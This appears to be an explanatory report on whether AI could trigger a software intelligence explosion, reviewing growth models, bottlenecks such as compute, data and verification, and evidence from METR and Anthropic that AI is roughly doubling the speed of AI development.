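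The numerator is even less certain. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency growth. The highest is based on the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, and would by itself give an r of about 1.4. The lowest comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained old designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit doesn't depend on the scale of training. If only that factor counts, r is about 0.1.

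These estimates are too uncertain to show whether the true value is above or below 1, but they make values far above 1 look less likely for software on fixed hardware. Ho and Whitfill conclude that more analysis of the same historical data won't help much and that researchers need to run experiments.

High returns are also not enough without a closed loop, in which the improved technology does the research. Eth and Davidson cite an r of about 7 for computer hardware over its history and about 5 for recent AI chips, though they say these figures may be too high. Computing still improved only roughly exponentially, because humans did the research and their number did not grow in proportion to chip speed.

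### How fast and how large?

If r starts above 1, the explosion continues until diminishing returns or physical limits bring r back below 1. The explosion's size therefore depends on how much software can improve on the same hardware. Davidson and Houlden modelled this with a range of values for r, the initial speedup and the distance to those limits. They thought it about 60 per cent likely that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about 20 per cent likely that it would compress more than ten years into less than one.

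This forecast is of a large but limited acceleration, and the limit is based mostly on guesswork. To estimate how far software could improve, the forecasters asked various people how much more efficient than the human brain it might become, then had others review the answers. In an online discussion, a reply that appears to be Davidson's accepted a reader's criticism that the range was much too narrow. A wider range would put more probability on "really dramatic intelligence explosions", and presumably also on small ones, which would happen if the limits are close.

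### Adding up the loops

Setting L = CA assumes that AI does all the research. Today humans and AI do research together, and a more efficient algorithm helps only indirectly, by making models more capable. Cunningham and colleagues extend Jones's model to this case with a simple rule.

The rule uses elasticities, which measure the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 per cent and the others stay the same. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities of its steps. If the strengths of all the loops add up to more than 1, progress accelerates even with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power.

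Their basic model has two loops. In the first, the level of efficiency affects how easy it is to find further improvements. This loop's strength is 1 − β, the exponent of A in Jones's equation. In the second, better efficiency makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds improvements faster.

In the earlier case, with β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the first loop has a strength of 0.5. If a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds 1 per cent to the effective research workforce, the second loop has a strength of 0.6. The sum is 1.1, which is the earlier growth exponent p. But if the same gain adds only 0.8 per cent to the workforce, because AI can't help with some of the work, the second loop's strength falls to 0.48. The sum is then 0.98, and the growth rate slowly falls.

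The model can include more loops. For example, better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which improve AI further. Such loops could push the total above 1 even when the software loops alone fall short, though building data centres takes longer than changing a program. When several things accumulate at once, their effects can't simply be added, so the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of a matrix of elasticities exceeds 1.

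### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues put rough numbers into the two-loop model. After some rearrangement, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three factors multiply to more than 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor, r, is set to 1 on the grounds that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.

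For the third factor, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Across past models, an increase of about 15 per cent in training compute has been associated with one more point on the index. They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal increase in compute, which makes the third factor about 6.5.

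The middle factor must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point of capability must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by that much.

Nobody has directly measured how much each extra point raises productivity, so the estimate is an average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In between, Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

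The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed elsewhere reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4 per cent per point. Even if people do complete their tasks faster, research speeds up by less, because it also depends on experiments that need computer time.

Other errors could work in the opposite direction. The 15 per cent threshold assumes that r is 1. With Ho and Whitfill's central value of 1.89 for language models, the threshold drops to about 8 per cent, slightly below the 9 per cent return implied by the reported fourfold gain. That 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold during the last four of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 19 per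 cent per point, above even the 15 per cent threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to keep rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026. This shows that researchers find the agents much more useful than before, but it also means research effort may now be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, in which case r could be below 1.

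The assumption that better algorithms can stand in for more compute may also be wrong. If many innovations help only large models, progress on a fixed stock of chips would stall once developers had found the innovations that suit the scale those chips allow. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit ever larger models because they kept building larger models. With a fixed stock of chips, developers would have a reason to look for methods that work at a constant scale, and might find them.

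The calculation is therefore weak evidence that the loop was not yet sustaining itself. It is more useful as a guide to what to measure, since a laboratory could test how much each new model raises the laboratory's research productivity.

### A reproduction number for AI

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published the same month, reaches a closely related condition by a different route. Burtsev, of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, asks what happens to one small improvement in AI's ability to do research. It may lead to a larger improvement in the next development cycle, or to a smaller one. The answer depends on a "recursive reproduction number":

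R = χa/σ

Here a is how much a small gain in capability could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the fraction of that potential that survives testing, integration and deployment in the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, small gains grow from cycle to cycle.

R shares its name with the reproduction number of an epidemic, which is the average number of people each patient infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, however many people are already infected. Similarly, R can pass 1 at any level of AI capability, including one well below human level.

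Jones's model with AI researchers is a special case of Burtsev's. If capability is the logarithm of A, then χa equals λ and σ equals β, so R equals r. Burtsev's version makes it easier to see the different ways a loop can fail. For example, if people take months to check an AI's excellent ideas, those ideas might add little to the next model, which would lower χ without any change in the AI's ability.

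In the simplest version of the model, adding staff or money does not change R, because it speeds up the gains and the exhaustion of easy ideas equally. The speed of progress is therefore not evidence of whether R is above or below 1. The time an improvement takes to feed back into research, which is close to Ord's generation time, does not change the threshold, but it limits how fast gains are amplified. If R is 1.2 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, however much research the laboratory does.

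Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which capability approaches a fixed ceiling. With no feedback, AI takes 24 years to reach a level labelled artificial general intelligence (AGI), halfway to the ceiling, and 96 years to reach superintelligence, four-fifths of the way. In one run, R rises slightly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, which is still enough to bring AGI forward to year 13 and superintelligence to year 25. In another run, R never reaches 1, but superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration and has no measurements of a, χ or σ, so the dates are not forecasts. The runs do show that the effect of feedback changes more gradually around R = 1 than the word "criticality" suggests.

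The most distinctive result is that rival laboratories could together start an explosion that none of them could start alone. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8, which is too low to sustain an acceleration. If each also picks up enough of the other's improvements to add 0.3, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. A measurement inside one company could miss this.

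## Which bottlenecks could stall the loop?

Research often depends on an input that the others can't replace. Such a bottleneck can stall the loop even if the returns to research, r, look high enough to sustain it. For example, if testing an idea takes a week on a large computer, more ideas don't help once all the computers are busy. Jones's equation leaves out bottlenecks because it treats research effort as a single quantity, which assumes that a laboratory short of one input can always use more of another.

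### Why the slowest tasks take over

Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other, as with gas and electric heating. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, as with a lock and its key. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (unrelated to the σ in Burtsev's formula). At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, they can partly replace each other, but a shortage of one still limits output, however much there is of the other. At 1 and above, adding more of either input can raise output without limit.

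*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones) treats research as a large set of tasks, some of which machines can do. Suppose a project takes 50 hours of data analysis and 50 hours of human judgement. If a machine makes the analysis 100 times faster, the project takes 50½ hours, 99 per cent of which is judgement. Speeding up the analysis further can save at most another half hour. The economist William Baumol noticed the same pattern in whole economies. Industries that improve quickly, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, so growth comes to depend on the industries that improve slowly. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices at great speed but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

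If research tasks are complements, automating some of them once raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If AI takes over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year, growth is faster but steady, because a fixed number of researchers can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. Aghion and colleagues find that technology becomes infinite in finite time if AI takes over every task. Partial automation can be enough to produce this result only if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is at least 1.

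How low is the ceiling while people still do some of the work? Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a formula. Let L be the number of human researchers and α the share of research tasks that AI can do. Even with unlimited AI labour on those tasks, research output cannot exceed

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Dividing by L gives the largest possible multiple of what the same people could do alone:

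| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | about 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 134,000 times |

With 90 per cent of the tasks automated, everyone can move to the remaining tenth, which puts ten times as many people on each of those tasks. At σ = 0, this is the whole gain. At σ = 0.61, the gain is about 37 times as large, because the laboratory can also make up for scarce human work by doing vastly more of the automated work. For example, it might try thousands of settings instead of asking an expert to pick a good one.

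So a real bottleneck can still allow an enormous speedup. The size of that speedup depends heavily on σ, which nobody has estimated for AI research. The value of 0.61 comes from a model of the wider economy.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a much lower value of 0.3 for the American economy and get correspondingly modest results. In one calculation, machines become infinitely productive at cognitive tasks that now account for a third of GDP, yet total output rises by less than a fifth, partly because the calculation doesn't move the freed workers to other tasks. In their simulations of gradual automation, growth speeds up slowly for at least 50 years. Even in the most extreme version, where the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income doesn't become infinite until about 2060, after the last human tasks have been automated.

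### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Tadepalli builds this ceiling into a model of the feedback loop. In the model, the number of human researchers and the stock of chips that run AI researchers stay fixed, and better AI technology helps research by raising capability and efficiency. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research that AI does per unit of computation on the tasks it can already do.

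If only efficiency improves, AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks, and the pace of research approaches a limit set by the people doing the rest. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour has to cover more tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 100 human researchers and enough chips to run AI equal to another 1,000. Extending the AI to every task lets the laboratory use all of this labour well, but output can't exceed that of 1,100 researchers. As ideas get harder to find, a workforce of fixed size eventually makes slower progress.

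An explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling. Tadepalli proves that long-run growth depends on the smaller of these two returns, so a high return can't make up for a low one. If both returns are above 1, technology becomes infinite in finite time.

The efficiency return is Tadepalli's r from the previous section, 1.07 with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The capability return is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks that shows which ones AI can do. Tadepalli infers this return from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more training compute.

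To turn a longer horizon into a share of research automated, he needs to know how much work consists of long tasks. He fits a curve to 96 tasks that METR had paid skilled people to complete. According to this curve, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. With σ at 0.61, each doubling of cumulative research then raises the ceiling about elevenfold. The capability return is the number of doublings in that increase, 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

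This figure looks well above 1, but it is based on only the 15 of 96 tasks that took people more than four hours. Starting the curve at one hour instead of four lowers the return to about 1.4. If tasks also can't replace each other at all, the return falls to about 0.5, which is too low for an explosion. METR's tasks also have a clear scope and automatic scoring, which many research problems lack.

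To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli randomly drew 200,000 sets of values for the six inputs from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. Capability alone was sufficient in 37 per cent, efficiency alone in 7 per cent, and neither was in the remaining 7 per cent.

The 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. He chose the ranges to cover the published estimates, which mostly describe past AI development, and the model could be wrong in ways that none of the draws reflect. A result of around half is unsurprising because the efficiency estimate is uncertain and close to the threshold. The model also leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could make an explosion harder. But it also assumes AI never takes over all research, and it counts judgement better than that of the best human researchers only as a gain in efficiency, so it could miss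 an easier route to an explosion.

Efficiency was the smaller return in 80 per cent of the draws. Learning how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 per cent. No draw in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, but 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. The most useful measurement would therefore be the rate of decline in the computation needed to run leading models at a fixed level of performance.

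It would also help anyone trying to prevent an explosion. In the model, keeping the efficiency return at or below 1 is enough to prevent one, however fast capability improves. That means lowering the return by about 6 per cent if the central estimate is right, but by 60 per cent if the true value is at the top of the interval.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 per cent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the stock of chips for experiments stays the same, each researcher gets a thousandth as much computing power.

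In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether research labour can replace this computing power. If it can't (σ below 1), a software intelligence explosion happens in their model only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then set off an explosion.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds by buying so much more computing power that it takes up a larger share of the research budget, this suggests that computing power and researchers are substitutes. Using this approach, they estimate σ at 2.58, well above the threshold.

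But a laboratory may need experiments nearly as large as its leading models, which have grown very quickly. The price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages, even though each unit of computation got cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count these large experiments instead of raw computing power, their estimate of σ falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which suggests that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

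Neither estimate is reliable. The companies don't publish how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assume that it was always a third of what the companies used for training. They took this ratio from a 2024 news report about OpenAI, and it is hard to reconcile with the estimate that experiments used 90 per cent. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. Assuming a constant ratio also fixes the number of large experiments in advance, although the second estimate needs that number to vary. The first estimate drops to 0.89, just below the threshold, when they calculate the price of computing power differently.

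Sceptics have therefore borrowed estimates from other industries. In American manufacturing, σ between labour and capital is about 0.7. If the same held for AI research, and labour and computing power had equal weight, even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers could make software progress only about six times faster. This limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1, to about 30 times at 0.83 and 1,000 times at 0.91.

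Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that a limit below ten is implausible. With abundant labour, a laboratory could design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. The manufacturing studies also cover only modest changes in the number of workers, whereas an explosion would multiply AI labour by thousands or more and make the workers smarter and faster.

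Better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so when efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. One objection is that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Forethought replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power for ten years, making such experiments scarcer, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is the best of the replies, though research staffs also grew quickly over that period, which may have compensated for the worsening shortage. Forethought itself gives only a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

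Smaller experiments help only if their results carry over to large models. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson identifies whether they do as a central point of dispute. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how the loop could stall if results don't carry over, in which capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithm quality A. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 multiplies capability by ten, but raising A further has no effect until the laboratory gets more chips.

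Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Chinese laboratories with far less computing power than the leading companies have tried to use what they have more efficiently, and that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. But laboratories that are behind can also train their models on the output of better ones, and Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies illicitly did this with its models. A leading laboratory has no better model to copy, so DeepSeek's success is only limited evidence of what such a laboratory could do with a fixed stock of chips.

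AI agents doing research may also run out of ideas before they run out of chips. In a METR experiment from July 2026, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors could still find improvements for roughly $2,500 per 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents' result comes from a single run, but it shows how more AI labour could stop helping even on a task with a clear score.

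More chips would relieve some of these shortages, but companies also need places to put them. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### Training time, data and the outside world

Eth and Davidson list training time as a second major obstacle, alongside the shortage of chips for experiments, because each new generation of AI can take months to train. If better algorithms double efficiency, a developer can train an equally good model in half the time or a better model in the same time. A developer that always chose the shorter run would get new models ever more quickly, but they would be no more capable than the old ones. A minimum training time would slow the loop, but it wouldn't stop progress.

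A shortage of good data could be more serious. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Filtering out bad text, for instance, improves a model, but a laboratory can get most of that gain only once. Other researchers think that better algorithms mostly help models learn more from the same data. If so, data needn't become a bottleneck.

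AI can also produce its own training data, and this works best where a program can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how a model can generate many mathematics problems with solutions, discard those that fail a check, and provide the rest as training data for its successor. Without such checks, training on a model's output can make its successors worse. Companies are also building many virtual environments in which models learn by trial and error.

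Chen and colleagues find in their survey that self-improvement depends on how well the results can be checked. It works well in programming and mathematics, and less well where answers are hard to verify. One study they cite tested nine language models on literary translation. When the models revised their drafts, the style and fluency improved, but the translations did not become much more faithful. Faithfulness is harder to check than fluency because it requires comparing the translation with the original.

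Some checks also take time that no computer can shorten. If a trial takes six months to show whether a treatment works, an AI designing treatments gets two rounds of results a year, however fast it thinks. It can run many trials at once, but it must wait for the results of one round before using them to design the next. This slows research on language models less, because its experiments are mostly computations. The delay matters more for abilities that a model can learn only from people or physical objects.

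### When only some abilities speed up

A shortage of chips could slow every kind of AI progress, but a shortage of checkable answers might hold back some abilities while others improve quickly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI without getting much better at other work, such as running a kindergarten.

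Progress of this kind would be very uneven. It could transform programming, mathematics and other subjects where results can be checked quickly and reliably, while work that is harder to check changed slowly. But advances in the first group could also help the second. An AI that was good only at optimising algorithms might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with tasks where data is scarce.

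Even the narrow loop could run for a while and then stall. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Some gains also have a natural limit. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can get only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary accelerations "growth spurts" and think they are likely, because AI will probably help with some parts of training much more than others. A sudden acceleration in one measure of efficiency is therefore weak evidence that the whole loop can sustain itself.

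A narrow acceleration could be dangerous even if it brought few economic benefits. Jones points out that the slow tasks that limit growth don't limit harm in the same way, because damaging one essential part of a system can be enough to stop it. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering might help someone hack into the financial system or a virology laboratory long before AI could do most other jobs.

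## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development a lot at Anthropic. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company now improves its models about twice as fast as it used to. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied data that AI companies normally keep secret, including headcount, algorithmic efficiency, training compute and the scores of unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

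But a company can double its speed without starting a runaway process. The gain might come only once, or continue only as long as investors pay for more staff and chips. The evidence for a speedup is therefore much better than the evidence that the speedup can sustain itself.

### What METR found

METR's main measure is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also draws on the interviews and other data, and judges overall that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

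The result depends on METR's choice of comparison. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that the index understates Anthropic's early progress. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, but the true earlier rate was 13.5 points, the speed-up would be 1.4 times rather than 1.9. The other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

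The index also covers mostly tasks that a program or another language model can grade. METR is less sure about "messy" tasks that are harder to define, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. The doubling could therefore reflect the uneven progress that Cunningham and colleagues expect, with much faster gains in programming than in work that is hard to check. But METR also says its estimate could be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful new models are in practice.

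Readers can check little of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the removed details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks". METR acknowledges that the public has to trust its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

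Anthropic's public risk report in August stated that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below two but called a larger speedup plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the confidential version. In a companion review of the risk report, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated R&D.

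### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, this means Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as before, and would be progressing 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR calls the 80 per cent figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

By April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. A new training method like this can speed up progress across the industry even if people invent it without help from AI.

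A company can also get ahead of the trend by building a larger model than usual. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's Mythos cost about five times as much as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large. Such a jump brings future progress forward, so progress can't continue at the same rate. Todd found this explanation more plausible than the idea that AI had made Anthropic's researchers three times as fast. METR, which had access to Anthropic's records of training compute, is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration over the year as a whole.

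If that is right, software progress must have sped up by much more than the headline figure suggests. Suppose software and training compute each accounted for half of Anthropic's earlier progress, close to Tadepalli's split for METR's time horizon, and compute's contribution stayed the same. Software progress would then have had to triple for total progress to double, since ½ + 3 × ½ = 2. METR writes that it would have expected diminishing returns and the dependence on compute to make such a large acceleration difficult.

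People still lead the research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully autonomous contributions, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR also found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. The finding also doesn't address whether progress can keep accelerating, only whether it can continue.

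### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic's own figures from June 2026 suggest a much larger effect. In May, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median answer was a fourfold gain in productivity. By October, staff who used the best internal model reported an average gain of about 12 times, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

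People are bad at estimating such gains. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a METR trial from early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower. AI tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is not evidence about today's models, but the programmers' misjudgement is a reason to distrust the newer polls. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the claims of a twelvefold gain very weak evidence. Employees gave quick answers in informal Slack polls, and a gain for one person doesn't mean the whole company gains as much.

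Even an accurate answer wouldn't measure research speed. Suppose a project takes ten days, four for programming and six for running experiments and deciding what to do next. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the project still takes about 6.3 days, so it is only about 1.6 times faster overall. Anthropic has already run into a limit of this kind, because people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

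AI also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic would hardly have had someone spend four years on this, so the fixes did not save it four years of research.

Anthropic accepts that the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But METR's *Notes* summarises an argument by Thomas Kwa that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers. For example, if the value of a researcher's work rises with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code is worth twice as much. If value rises with the square root, it is worth 2.8 times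 as much.

Anthropic's tests suggest that Claude is much better at carrying out research than at directing it. In one test, Anthropic sets the goal and how the result is scored, and Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. The average speedup rose from about 3-fold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour and asked its models to suggest a next step from the same point. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude can evidently help people avoid some mistakes, but the second result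 is a poor sign for a laboratory that wants to hand these decisions over entirely.

### What other laboratories and public records show

There is less evidence from other companies. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April 2026 that AI wrote or co-wrote a similar share of OpenAI's code. His claim has the same weaknesses as Anthropic's figure.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes two more specific results. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up one important calculation by 23 per cent, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had launched and monitored a training process whose results made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. In both cases AI improved AI, but the gains are modest for the field. If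 efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, it gains 1 per cent about every four days and 15 per cent in about eight weeks. A laboratory would need to make such discoveries regularly to change its overall pace.

The same METR review, from August 2026, looks for an acceleration in public records. Reports of security flaws rose sharply. Disclosed vulnerabilities in the widely used program cURL rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June, and those in the encryption library OpenSSL rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Mathematics also seemed to be speeding up, though this is harder to measure. The number of new combinatorics papers on the main preprint server roughly doubled between January and July. More papers need not mean proportionately more knowledge, and *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found no increase in results per paper.

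METR found no clear acceleration in any of the seven series of algorithm records it examined, which are the records most relevant to RSI. The chess program Stockfish has gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no sign of speeding up. AI's five contributions to the NanoGPT contest together account for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system also set the record for training a small image classifier, cutting the time by about 23 per cent, but people have made improvements of that size before.

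The flat public records could still be consistent with a doubling inside Anthropic. METR suggests that people may have spent much more money looking for security flaws than looking for better algorithms. Laboratories may also keep their best algorithms secret. Anthropic also limits how much its public model Fable 5 helps with building frontier language models, so outsiders may get less help than Anthropic's own staff. The public records are therefore only weak evidence against a speedup inside the company, but better evidence against the idea that anyone with access to a good model can now speed up research on algorithms.

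### Three accelerations that look alike

Even if METR's doubling is real and AI caused most of it, it could still be a one-off gain. An example with three imaginary laboratories shows how hard it is to tell. All three start at a speed of 1, meaning that each year they make as much progress as they would have made in a year at the old pace.

The first laboratory introduces AI tools over the course of a year. Its research speed doubles steadily during that year and then stays constant. The second uses investors' money to add enough staff and chips to double its speed every year. The third keeps the same staff and chips, but its AI gets better at research as it improves. Each time the laboratory makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, that progress makes its research about 65 per cent faster.

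| Time | Speed with a one-off gain | Speed with growing investment | Speed with self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 12 months | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 18 months | 2 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 21 months | 2 | 3.4 | 8 |

In the first year, the three laboratories make 1.5, 1.44 and 1.39 years' worth of progress, with the self-sustaining one slightly behind. No existing benchmark is precise enough to detect these differences, and METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is many times wider than they are. The laboratories separate quickly in the second year. The third laboratory's speed would become infinite at 24 months, but a minimum generation time or a bottleneck would slow it before then.

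The second laboratory is the hardest to recognise because its speed also keeps rising, but that rise depends on outside money. If investors stopped paying for more staff and chips after the first year, its speed would stop rising and then fall as ideas got harder to find.

A real company is a mixture of all three. Leading laboratories have been expanding their research staffs quickly, and this hiring helps even a laboratory with a strong AI feedback loop speed up or avoid slowing down. METR's comparison of the periods before and after October 2025 shows that the average speed rose, but it can't show whether the speed would keep rising if the hiring stopped.

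### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

In September 2026, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If 1 is the strength it needs, that puts today's loop between 0.1 and 0.2. METR published its study two months later, and its figures allow a rough check of his estimate.

On the simple reading above, AI raised Anthropic's speed from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. Anthropic's models had gained at least 16 points on the Epoch index since early 2025, when AI had little effect on research. Speed therefore rose by at most about 3 per cent per point, roughly a fifth of the 15 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues' calculation requires. By this measure, the loop would have to be about five times stronger to reach that figure, which agrees with the lower end of Naam's range.

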